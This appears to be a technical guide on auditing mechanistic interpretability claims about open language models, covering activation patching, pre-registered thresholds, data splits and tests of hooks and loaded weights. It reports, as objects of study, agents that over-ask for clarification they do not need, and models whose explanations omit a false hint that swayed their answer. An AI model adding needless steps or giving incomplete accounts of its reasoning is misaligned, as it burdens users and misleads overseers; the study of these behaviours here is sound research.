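# Designing a reliability audit of an open language model's internals, with controls for artefacts

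## What a reliability audit of a language model's internals tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computation of a neural network produces the network's behaviour. Researchers in the field open up a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and make mechanistic claims about it: statements that name a variable, a place in the network and what the network does with the variable there. "These three components copy the right name to the output" is one. A reliability audit is the final test of such claims. The auditors check whether each claim survives once they have ruled out artefacts, meaning results that come from the code, the prompts, the intervention or the search instead of the claimed mechanism. (An alignment audit is something else: there, investigators search a model for hidden aims, while a reliability audit starts from claims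 that somebody has already made.)

Anyone who holds a neural network's parameters can account for every output as arithmetic on vectors and matrices, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). That account is complete but nearly useless to a human reader, so researchers look for a simpler one in terms of concepts. The simpler account can turn out to be a "just-so" story with no connection to what the network does. This worry also applies to earlier research. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers built up a rich catalogue of information they could find inside models between 2016 and 2019, and adds that deciding what the mere presence of information proves still takes care.

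Access to a model's internals makes strict tests possible. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies because an experimenter can measure and change every internal quantity of a network exactly. Only people who have the parameters can do this. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read or alter its internal values, but when a model sits behind a company's interface, outsiders see little more than its text. Auditing a small model can take only a laptop. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used one to audit GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, and their 300-prompt run took about ten minutes. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but it remains the field's usual test case.

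### The network and the tools for reading it

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head looks back over the earlier positions, gives each a weight (researchers say that it "attends" to the positions with high weights) and adds a transformed mix of what it finds there to the stream at the current position. If the stream entering attention layer $i$ is $x_i$ and head $j$ outputs $h_{i,j}(x_i)$, the stream leaves as

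$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

A second block, the MLP, then transforms each position separately and adds its result to the stream too. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts them into probabilities for the next token. Because the components add to the stream, we can ask what one head contributed.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes during a run. Researchers use hooks to access them. A hook is a function attached to a point in the network that reads or replaces the activation there. The software library TransformerLens lets users load an open model, store any activation and add hooks that edit it as the model runs.

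Some tools read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained one on the 768 numbers of the stream at layer 8 to predict whether GPT-2 small would fail a prompt, and it scored 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A direction is a vector in activation space along which the network is supposed to represent a variable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to look for many directions at once. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAE in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit has 24,576 features, each with an automatic label such as "cryptographic keys".

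Other tools intervene in the model's computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, most crudely by setting it to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received, so many researchers substitute an average instead. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input. Researchers use these tools to look for circuits, small sets of components that they claim carry out a task.

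### One patching experiment, step by step

The best-known circuit performs a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and occurs twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

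Finding out which heads matter requires a second, corrupted prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed the second "John" to "Mary" to make the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer became "John". The experiment consists of three runs of the model and a simple calculation.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, and store the output of every attention head. "Mary" comes out ahead.
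2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits. "John" comes out ahead, so the logit difference (still Mary minus John) is negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but let a hook replace the output of one head with its stored output from the clean run.
4. Work out how far the patch moved the logit difference back towards its clean value:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

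In an invented example, if the clean run gives +3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, the effect is 2.1/7, or 0.3. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Zhang and Nanda repeated this for every head, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that the patched activation can be anything from the whole residual stream at one position down to a single neuron, not just a head's output.

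The method works because the two prompts are nearly identical. Components that deal with English grammar or with shops do much the same in both runs, so patching them changes little. Patching therefore finds only the components that handle the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists what various corruptions of the IOI sentence trace. Swapping the roles of John and Mary traces both the value and the position of the indirect object, while replacing the names but keeping the grammar traces where the model represents the names themselves.

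They also recommend the logit difference over most other measures, since it is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally. But the difference can also rise when a patch only damages the model. In the corrupted run "John" has the higher logit, and damage tends to lower it, which looks the same as if the patch had restored something. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

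The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour, restoring one is enough, but corrupting one has no effect. Restoring one has no effect when the behaviour needs both, even though corrupting one would disrupt it.

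Wang and colleagues combined several such methods to find a circuit of 26 heads. Broadly, some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "Name Mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda's simpler sweep, which tested one head at a time, detected only one of the three Name Movers, so a sweep's failure to detect a head is weak evidence that the head plays no part. Readers can run a version of the analysis in TransformerLens' public notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*.

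### What a testable claim must name

The claim "GPT-2 small has Name Mover heads" is too loose to test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that without a numerical threshold, a sceptical reader cannot tell whether such statements ("this head is an induction head") describe a real mechanism or a story fitted to noise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also reports that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers. For Wang and colleagues, for instance, a circuit consists of model components such as heads, while an earlier definition built circuits out of features.

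A claim becomes testable when it names six things. Here they are for the Name Movers (9.6 means layer 9, head 6):

| Part of the claim | Name Mover example |
|---|---|
| Variable | which name is the indirect object |
| Site | the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token |
| Operation | copying the name that the head attends to into the logits |
| Prompts | two-name sentences from the 15 templates |
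| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Strength of intervention | full replacement by activations from a sentence with three unrelated names |

The last row is the one that authors most easily leave out. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) writes it explicitly, with a number $\alpha$ that slides an activation from its clean to its corrupted value:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{corrupted}} - h_{\text{clean}})$$

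At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the replacement is complete. An effect measured at one value of $\alpha$ is not evidence about the effect at another value, which has to be measured separately.

The claim also needs a score. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the tested quantity as the average of a bounded score over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. The quantity is undetermined unless the score, inputs and interventions are all specified. For example, on IOI, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7% accuracy on similar sentences. Most of the gap probably comes from scoring. Wang and colleagues only compared the two names with each other, whereas Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the first word the model generated to be the right name.

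*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets out much the same requirements: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening, and clear criteria for success and failure. It finds that many current interpretations do not meet them.

### Four sources of artefact

A well-specified claim can still rest on a result that has nothing to do with the mechanism. An error in the code can produce such a result. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, copied activations between two runs and saw an effect of the expected size, but later traced it to prompts of unequal length, which had put the copied activations out of position. The choice of prompts can also mislead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the "cryptographic keys" feature fired strongly when GPT-2 small failed at IOI, but only because the model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone handed over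 "the keys". The intervention itself can create an effect. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with random noise, a head that normally helps with IOI appeared to do harm, probably because the noise had produced off-distribution activations, which the model does not produce on ordinary inputs. Finally, a search over many candidates can turn up a strong feature by chance. The "keys" feature was the strongest of 24,576 candidates in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's main run, but it came top in only one of five runs with different random seeds.

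### From "present" to "causally used"

Even with all of that under control, an experiment may support a weaker claim than the one researchers make from it. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four claims that researchers often move between, though none implies the next: present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used. A variable is present at a site if a probe can read it there. It is attributed if ablation or patching traces its effect to a few components. A site is perturbable if changing the activation there changes the output. The variable is causally used only if the output depends on which value the variable takes.

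In Eftekharizadeh's own experiment, models answer multiple-choice questions that open with a false hint, a sentence saying that a domain expert chose a particular wrong option. The hint raises the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. When the models then have to explain their answers, they seldom mention the expert. The remaining question is whether the computation behind the explanation still uses the hint.

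The hint is certainly present inside Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, where a fitted set of directions accounts for about 94% of the variation between hints on test data. This is weak evidence that the model uses the hint, because the hint's words are in the prompt and the early layers carry them whether or not anything later uses them. The attempt to attribute the hint's effect to particular components was inconclusive. On the explanation run, the top-ranked components had 1.85 times the effect of a matched random set, short of the factor of 2 required in advance, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread. Such components may still exist.

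The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small are strongly attributed but only weakly perturbable. They have the strongest direct positive effect on the logit difference of any heads in the model, yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little to the copying took it over. An auditor who ran only the knockout would conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter, and one who ran only the attribution would expect the model to fail the task without them.

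The gap between a site where perturbation changes the output and one the model causally uses is the easiest to miss, because the experiment appears to succeed. Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the answering run into the explaining run, and the measured output moved by 0.194. Patching in activations from a run whose hint named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189. With prompts of matched length, the part of the effect that depended on which option the hint named was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022. The output therefore responds to foreign activations at that site, but the experiment gives no evidence that it responds to the hint's content. The second patch is a kind of null intervention, matched to the real one but without the claimed content. Without it, the 0.194 would have looked like evidence of use. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in the field,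 describes a related problem that Makelov and colleagues diagnosed in 2024, in which patching along a direction can change the output even though the behaviour may not depend on that direction.

Eftekharizadeh does not treat attribution, transfer between runs or readability as strictly required for use, because a network could use a variable by a route that none of these measures detects. A failed test therefore supports a verdict of "not established" only for the site, output measure and strength that the auditors tried, and the network may still use the variable by another route.

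## Fixing the claims and the order of tests before the final run

An auditor has to pick a site, an output measure and a strength, and there are often dozens of candidates for each. If the picking happens after the results are in, chance alone will supply something to report. Suppose a team tests 40 independent sites that have nothing to do with the behaviour, using a test that wrongly passes 5% of such sites. The probability that at least one passes is

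$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87,$$

and on average two will pass. Sites in a real network are not independent. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold similar vectors, so their tests tend to pass or fail together, and the true figure for 40 layers would be lower than 87%. But searches rarely stop at sites. Two strengths and three output measures turn 40 sites into 240 tests. Run on all 24,576 of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's features, a 5% test would pass about 1,200 by luck. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists methods for testing many hypotheses at once among the things that statisticians could contribute to circuit research.

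One remedy is to make each test stricter, though this makes real effects harder to detect. If each of the 40 sites has to pass at 0.125% instead of 5%, the overall chance of a false positive stays at or below 5%, even when the tests are dependent. The other remedy is to search freely on one set of data, then test a single site at the 5% level on data that nobody has looked at. This only works if the team writes down the claim, and the rule for judging it, before opening the fresh data.

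### The claim register

The register lists the claims under audit. Each entry gives the six parts of a testable claim (variable, site, operation, prompts, model and strength), the predicted result, the result that would falsify the claim, and the comparison the team will use. "Model" should mean one particular trained copy. *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of claims about a simulated fly visual system, found that the circuit that met its criterion varied between trained copies and with how researchers divided the network into parts.

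An entry can also state how much testing the claim will need. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a small pilot can predict this for a claim about mechanism, so researchers can register the estimate with the claim, as they do for clinical trials.

A study of expert modularity shows what such entries look like in practice. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, asked whether groups of experts in Command A+, an open-weight model with 218 billion parameters, each serve one language or one skill. They recorded which experts the router favoured for each kind of text and froze six "families" of 16 experts before ablating any of them. Recast as a register entry, their claim about Arabic reads:

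| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | these 16 experts form a module for Arabic |
| Intervention | stop the router from choosing them, at every layer |
| Measure | rise in the model's prediction loss, in nats per token |
| Comparison | 16 experts drawn at random, about ten times |
| Predicted result | the loss on Arabic rises by more than the random average plus two standard deviations, and no other language suffers more than a third as much |
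| Falsifying result | either condition fails |

The Arabic family passed comfortably. Loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats, against a random band of 0.64, and the worst side effect, on English, was 0.43. The Spanish and mathematics families also passed, making three of six. But Spanish met the one-third limit by only 0.002, and the code family missed it by 0.009. When Salomone and colleagues applied a stricter rule that allowed for sampling error, only Arabic passed. The main runs used a compressed copy of the model, and when the team repeated the ablations at full numerical precision, Spanish narrowly failed the original rule too.

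The stricter rule was not pre-registered. Adding it cannot have produced the Arabic result, but it does make the paper's headline more sceptical, at one module in six rather than the three in six under the registered rule. The paper rightly reports both counts. A better pre-registration would have specified how uncertainty counts against the threshold and which measure to use, because ablating the mathematics experts harmed general reasoning when scored by task accuracy but looked selective when scored by the likelihood of the correct solution.

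### Thresholds that can fail

A threshold set in advance is worth little if the result cannot miss it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann set four numerical bars for a full explanation of a two-layer transformer that checks nested brackets:

- the explanation's predictions may diverge from the model's by less than $10^{-4}$ on average;
- its weights may differ from the model's by a mean squared error below $10^{-3}$, after allowing for equivalent rearrangements;
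- the predicted effects of patching single components must correlate with the measured effects above 0.99;
- the predicted effects of ablating single components must do the same.

On the first network McCann studied, the results were bound to pass the last three bars, because the explanation was that network's own trained weights in a tidier form, and the formula for predicting ablation effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. Only the first bar was a real test, and the result missed it, at 1.74 times the threshold.

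McCann's original plan called for an explanation compiled from a hand-written program and a gradient-based estimate of the patching effects. McCann replaced both and gave reasons, but reports only "one deviation" from the plan, a change to how the network was trained. A deviations log should have listed all three. Whenever a team changes its method, it should check again whether a result could still fail the pass thresholds.

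The thresholds became meaningful tests when McCann compared separately trained copies of the network. Predictions from one copy correlated with measurements on the others at only 0.52 to 0.69.

### Development, selection and test data

Eftekharizadeh divided the 2,116 multiple-choice questions of the false-hint study into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. Development data are for building and discarding methods, selection data for settling the last choices and rehearsing the complete analysis, and test data for the final result. A hash (a fixed scrambling) of each question's identifier determined its split, so nobody could quietly move an awkward question. The software opens the test split only on an explicit command, does not repeat a random seed that has already finished, and closes the split after the three planned seeds.

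These precautions mattered for one model, Llama-3.2-1B, where using only the selection data would have meant publishing a finding that did not hold up on the test split. On the selection split, erasing the direction that carried the hint had an effect of +0.0018, with an interval from +0.0003 to +0.0035, which excludes zero and so looks like a small success. On the test split, the effect was −0.0006, with an interval from −0.0013 to +0.0001.

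The team decides the size of the test set beforehand and analyses it only once. Eftekharizadeh calculated that the main model needed 154 usable questions. Because 12.5% of the questions in development had been unusable, the test set needed 154/0.875 = 176 questions, which Eftekharizadeh rounded up to 200. If fewer than 154 proved usable, the stopping rule was to report the shortfall and not add questions. Without such a rule, a team can keep adding data until the interval happens to exclude zero, which raises the real error rate well above 5%. Teams that need to watch results as they arrive can use Asiaee's "anytime-valid" method, whose guarantee holds whenever they stop.

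Plans still go wrong, and the deviations log records how. Eftekharizadeh had registered the model's written explanation as the primary measure. It was too coarse because the model always writes its most probable next token, so a small edit usually leaves the text unchanged. In one seed of the main model's test run, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons were exactly zero. Eftekharizadeh had spotted the problem before reading any test result, kept the label "primary" on the failed measure, and drew the conclusions from next-token probabilities instead. A log entry needs to include the change, the reason, the date and, above all, whether anyone had already seen the test results.

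### The order of the tests

The plan also fixes the order in which the team runs its tests:

1. Code: do the hooks read and change the intended activations?
2. Behaviour: does the unmodified model show the behaviour at the claimed rate?
3. Prompts: does the behaviour follow the claimed variable when the wording around it changes?
4. Intervention validity: are the edited activations of a kind that the model produces by itself?
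5. Null comparisons: does the real intervention do more than a matched one without the claimed content?
6. Repetition: does the result return with new seeds, new prompts and, where the claim covers them, new models?

Each test assumes that the earlier ones passed. A null comparison is uninformative if both interventions write to the wrong position, and repeating an experiment with a confounded prompt repeats the confound. Most of the early tests also take little compute. When a test fails, the team repairs the fault and reruns everything after it, even if later tests had passed. Eftekharizadeh interpreted the final results in a similar way, checking the integrity of the data first, then the next-token measure against its nulls, then the written explanations. A good result on one measure could not make up for a failure on another.

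Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, show that testing the prompt before examining a model's internals can save a lot of work. They had planned to study agents that ask the user a question, receive the answer and then ask again, which three models did in 45 to 67% of episodes. Before looking inside any model, they changed the prompt to include the agent's own earlier question. Re-asking fell to zero in both models they retested. The agents had re-asked because the first question was missing from their input, so searching for the components responsible would have wasted time.

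### The over-asking study

Zavattari and colleagues studied a different failure, in which an agent asks for clarification it doesn't need. For example, a user tells the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though the workspace holds only one addressed to Sam. They claim that changing the residual stream along a single direction, at the last token of the prompt, can switch the agent between asking and acting.

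The test required models that sometimes ask and sometimes act when the request is clear. Only five of thirteen candidate families qualified, so "five out of five" applies only to models on which the test was possible. The paper is also inconsistent about the eight excluded families. In the main text, six always or never asked and two gave unusable replies, while the appendix lists five and three. The discrepancy matters little here, but auditors should settle in the register which families to exclude and why.

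The direction $d$ comes from a probe trained to tell episodes in which the model asked from episodes in which it acted. The episodes come in pairs with identical instructions, and both members of a pair always go into the same split. If $h$ is the activation and $d$ has length 1, the intervention sets the component of $h$ along $d$ to a target $t$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h + (t - h\cdot d)\,d.$$

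At the milder dose, $t$ is the average component in training episodes where the model acted, $\mu_{\text{act}}$. The stronger dose overshoots that average by the gap between the two groups' averages, so $t = \mu_{\text{act}} + (\mu_{\text{act}} - \mu_{\text{ask}})$. Zavattari and colleagues chose the site and dose that worked best on training episodes, froze them, and measured how many over-asks flipped to actions in the test episodes.

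| Model | Layer | Flipped, stronger dose | Flipped, milder dose | Random direction, milder dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 of 26 | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

At every site tested, a random direction flipped at most 1 episode in 74. The headline comparison of 72–100% against almost nothing is unfair, because there was no random arm at the stronger dose. At the milder dose, the contrast shrinks to 12–20% against zero in four of the families. Even that comparison is not matched for size, because the asking and acting episodes have nearly the same average along a random direction, so moving an activation to that average barely changes it. Nobody recorded how far each intervention pushed. The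 random arm shows that the patching code does not flip decisions by itself, but it does not rule out that any push of the same size would flip them.

When Qwen wrote full replies under the intervention, 95% of them acted on the correct object, which would be unexpected if the large push had merely damaged the model. The evidence for the claim is weaker on gemma, where the team also tried a "style" direction, which separates prompts telling the model always to ask from prompts telling it never to ask. At the milder dose, the style direction flipped all 76 episodes, while the probe's direction flipped 9. So intervening at that layer can change gemma's decision, but the probe's direction is not especially effective at doing so.

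A second probe classified requests as ambiguous or clear. In four families its output was "clear" even when the model went on to ask for clarification. In the two families where the team edited the probe's direction, the model's choice hardly changed. The information was present at that site, but these tests did not detect the model using it.

Zavattari and colleagues also built a correction for Qwen that intervened only when the two probes disagreed, with one indicating that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. Over three seeds, a simulated supervisor had to step in 9, 0 and 2 times per 200 episodes, down from 67, 65 and 72 without the correction. Simply telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions raised the counts to 80, 66 and 82.

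#### Two predictions that failed

The study's best use of advance commitments was on a different question, when to retrain only the layers where the direction works instead of the whole network. Localized retraining succeeded on Qwen, but after it gemma never asked any questions. The two models differed in the angle between the probe's direction and the style direction, so the team wrote down a rule that localized retraining works when these directions are nearly perpendicular. By that rule, OLMo-3, where they were closest to perpendicular, should have passed, but it failed because the retrained model dropped too many legitimate questions.

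A revised rule added the depth of the site, and the two rules disagreed about the model Phi-4. The original rule predicted success, while the revised one predicted the loss of too many legitimate questions. Both were wrong, because the model kept enough legitimate questions but the supervisor's burden fell by only 28%, short of the required 50%. Zavattari and colleagues had agreed to stop if both rules made the same wrong prediction. They had not foreseen two different wrong predictions, but they followed the spirit of the agreement and did not fit a third rule.

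Two later seeds gave conflicting results for the retrained Phi-4. On one, it lost 11 legitimate questions, over the limit of 10, as the revised rule had predicted, and on the other it passed every criterion, as the original rule had predicted. The original rule had already failed on all three seeds of OLMo-3. The only evidence against the revised rule comes from Phi-4, whose result changed from seed to seed.

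#### How firm the commitments were

Before submission, the team commissioned an outside review of the code and data with instructions to refute the claims. The reviewer was an AI model. Its six findings changed the analysis: they led to the rule of freezing site and dose on training episodes, new uncertainty intervals for the supervisor's burden, an extra sparse-autoencoder test and more retraining runs. (The team's own checks had separately caught five code bugs.)

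The team therefore adopted the freezing rule after it had already swept sites on test episodes, so the final analysis did not use an untouched test set. The effect looks small, because in four families choosing the site on the training data gave the same site as the earlier sweep. In OLMo-3 it gave a different site, with a result of 72%. Choosing the best site on the test data would have raised that by eight points, to 80%.

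The greater weakness is that the authors kept their predictions in private notes. They decline to call this pre-registration, and admit that readers have "only our word" that the predictions came first. For the first two families, they wrote the notes some minutes after training began, though before the results. Salomone and colleagues do use the term, and they have released their frozen list of families, but they mention no outside registry either. Depositing a dated copy of the plan with a third party before the run would remove the doubt in both cases and take very little effort.

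### Holding out whole models

The retraining rules were claims about models in general, so each model counted as one observation, and five observations can't provide much support for a general rule. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bugaud proposes a procedure called predict-intervene-validate for claims this broad. Researchers first register a prediction and test it blind on models they have not yet examined. Next they intervene, with controls and a range of doses. Finally, they freeze every setting and check whether the claim itself holds under new conditions.

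Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a small, old type of recurrent network. The registered prediction scored 0.97 on 300 new networks (guessing would score 0.5). The frozen claim then held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale. Perhaps more telling, 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, so a reader who saw only the two that passed would not know how large the search had been.

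It is harder to hold out separately trained copies of a language model. Training 300 copies of Phi-4 for an audit is impractical, so claims about one model have to rely mostly on fresh prompts. For small models, a middle course is to use several separately trained copies, as McCann's work did with nine copies of Pythia-70m, an open model with about 70 million parameters.

### What a fixed plan costs

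Registering a plan in advance suits an audit better than it suits the exploratory work that makes up much of interpretability. A researcher who has to file a plan before opening a model may never look at the odd component that turns out to matter. An audit, however, begins with a claim that somebody has already made, and the auditor can still explore the development data freely. Eftekharizadeh's first method for finding the hint's direction assumed that a single axis could represent every option the hint might name. It failed a check on development data, and a better method replaced it before any test. Strict thresholds can even help discovery. McCann credits them with three of the project's most useful results, including the finding that separately trained copies compute the same thing in internal coordinates that differ by a rotation. Without a threshold of 0.99, it would have been easy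 to call correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 "broadly similar" and not investigate further.

A plan can also lock in a poor choice. Eftekharizadeh's rule picked the layer where the hint was easiest to read, to prevent anyone from choosing a layer because the intervention happened to work there. But the rule favours early layers close to the hint's own words (layers 2 and 3 in two of the models), and the explanation may depend on the hint elsewhere. Registering a weak control also doesn't make it stronger. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* calls pre-registration "no silver bullet", but expresses cautious optimism that it can make estimates of a model's performance more reliable.

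If the test data reveal something unexpected, the team can report it as exploratory and register a new test on new data. Eftekharizadeh had such a case with Llama-3.2-1B, which met the registered criterion on one of the two interventions. A check then showed that the real edits had been roughly three to twelve times larger than the null edits. Eftekharizadeh kept the pass in the results, reported the imbalance with it, and deferred an experiment with edits of equal size to a separate study.

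## Testing the hooks, the loaded weights and the token inputs

An error in the code seldom stops an interpretability experiment. The model still runs, and the script still prints an effect, often close to what everybody expected. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six faulty measurements from one research programme on four open-weight models, all of which at first looked like findings.

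Such errors can mislead an audit in either direction. If a hook never fires, the measured effect is zero, and the auditor may reject a true claim. If a hook writes to the wrong position, it disturbs the model, and the auditor may mistake the disturbance for a real effect. Six tests catch most of these faults. Most of the tests take only a few runs of the model, so a team can repeat them whenever it changes the model, the library version or the hook code.

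### Agreement with the reference implementation

Researchers usually download open models from HuggingFace, a company that hosts them and maintains *transformers*, the library with the standard code for running them. An interpretability library either wraps that code or replaces it with its own version, and a rewritten model may differ from the original. The first test runs both on the same tokens and compares the logits:

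```
ref  = original_model(tokens)
mine = hooked_model(tokens)
assert max_abs(ref - mine) < 1e-4     # 32-bit numbers, eager attention
```

The two rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after each operation and the two programs may add the same numbers in a different order. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who add new models to the library, lists how large a difference to expect:

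| Number format and attention code | Largest difference in one run |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager attention | normally below 0.00005, suspicious from 0.0001 |
| 32-bit, fused attention | below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager attention | below 0.01 |

Eager attention computes the scores, the weights and the weighted sum as separate steps, while fused attention does all three in one faster routine. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Its tolerance is 200 times wider than the normal 32-bit difference, so a test in bfloat16 could easily miss a real bug. It makes sense to run this test in 32-bit even if the experiment will use bfloat16.

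If the difference is 0.001 in 32-bit, it could come from a bug or from rounding that has built up over many layers. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit can show which. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision and a 64-bit number has 53, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of $2^{29}$, or about 500 million. By TransformerLens' rule, a difference that falls by about eight orders of magnitude was rounding, and one that stays the same size is a bug.

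To find the bug, the team compares the two models layer by layer and looks for the first place where they differ. Some faults leave a recognisable pattern. For example, if the embeddings (the vectors that the tokens start as) are wrong, the new code may lack a scaling factor that Gemma models apply to them. The guide recommends starting with a single token, which is enough to reveal most faults, and then moving to five or ten tokens and to longer texts. Longer inputs are necessary because a single token can only attend to itself, with a weight of 1 whatever its score, so a fault in the attention scores goes undetected.

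Mixture-of-experts models need a looser tolerance because a tiny rounding error can change which expert the router selects, and the two runs then diverge. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the logit errors in half precision.

### Weights that change on loading

For years, TransformerLens by default rewrote a model's weights while loading them, to make the model easier to analyse. The rewriting does not change the model's predictions, but it changes some of its activations, which can cause errors when someone combines tools from different sources.

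One of these changes is layer-norm folding. Before each attention or MLP block, a model such as GPT-2 normalises the residual stream $x$. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, $\bar{x}$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If $\hat{x} = (x-\bar{x})/\sigma$, and the next step multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, then

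$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b).$$

The library can therefore move $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the next matrix without changing the result. But a hook placed straight after the normalisation now reads $\hat{x}$ instead of the original model's $\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$.

Weight centring changes the residual stream itself. Since the normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, the mean of what each component writes to the stream has no effect on the output, and the library removes it from the weights in advance. Every later reading of the stream is then $x - \bar{x}$ instead of $x$. (This is only legitimate if the normalisation does subtract the mean. The RMSNorm used in Llama and Gemma models does not, so centring would change what those models predict.)

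An SAE trained on raw activations then receives vectors of a kind it has never seen. In a common design, feature $j$ fires with strength

$$f_j = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned. Subtracting $\bar{x}$ from every entry lowers the quantity $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ by $\bar{x}$ times the sum of the entries of $w_j$. In an invented example, if the mean is 0.5 and the entries of $w_j$ sum to 4, the quantity falls by 2, and a feature that should have fired at 1.5 stays silent. Other features switch on that should be off. No error message appears, and the SAE still returns a list of active features, each with its label. Probes and directions fail in the same way if they come from one version of the weights and the team applies them to the other.

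The agreement test can't detect this, because both versions of the weights make the same predictions. It can also raise a false alarm if it compares raw logits, because another loading step shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, leaving probabilities and logit differences unchanged. The remedy is to compare activations at the site itself, and to store with every direction, probe or SAE a record of which weights it belongs to.

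TransformerLens 3.0 reversed the default. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps HuggingFace's weights as they are, so its logits and activations match the original model. The old loader, HookedTransformer, still folds and centres the weights, but the maintainers have deprecated it and plan to remove it in the next major version. Anyone who needs the old numbers can call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. A team that upgrades halfway through a project and keeps its saved directions will have the basis problem in reverse, because it will be applying directions from the processed model to raw activations.

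*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) warns that quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, also changes the activations that interventions act on. This can change a verdict. Salomone and colleagues' Spanish experts passed when the model was compressed but narrowly failed at full precision.

### An edit of size zero

With the model itself in order, the tests turn to the hook. An edit that changes nothing must leave the logits exactly as they were:

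```
base   = run(tokens)
stored = record(tokens, site)
same   = run(tokens, hook = write(stored, site))
assert same == base                   # identical to the last bit
```
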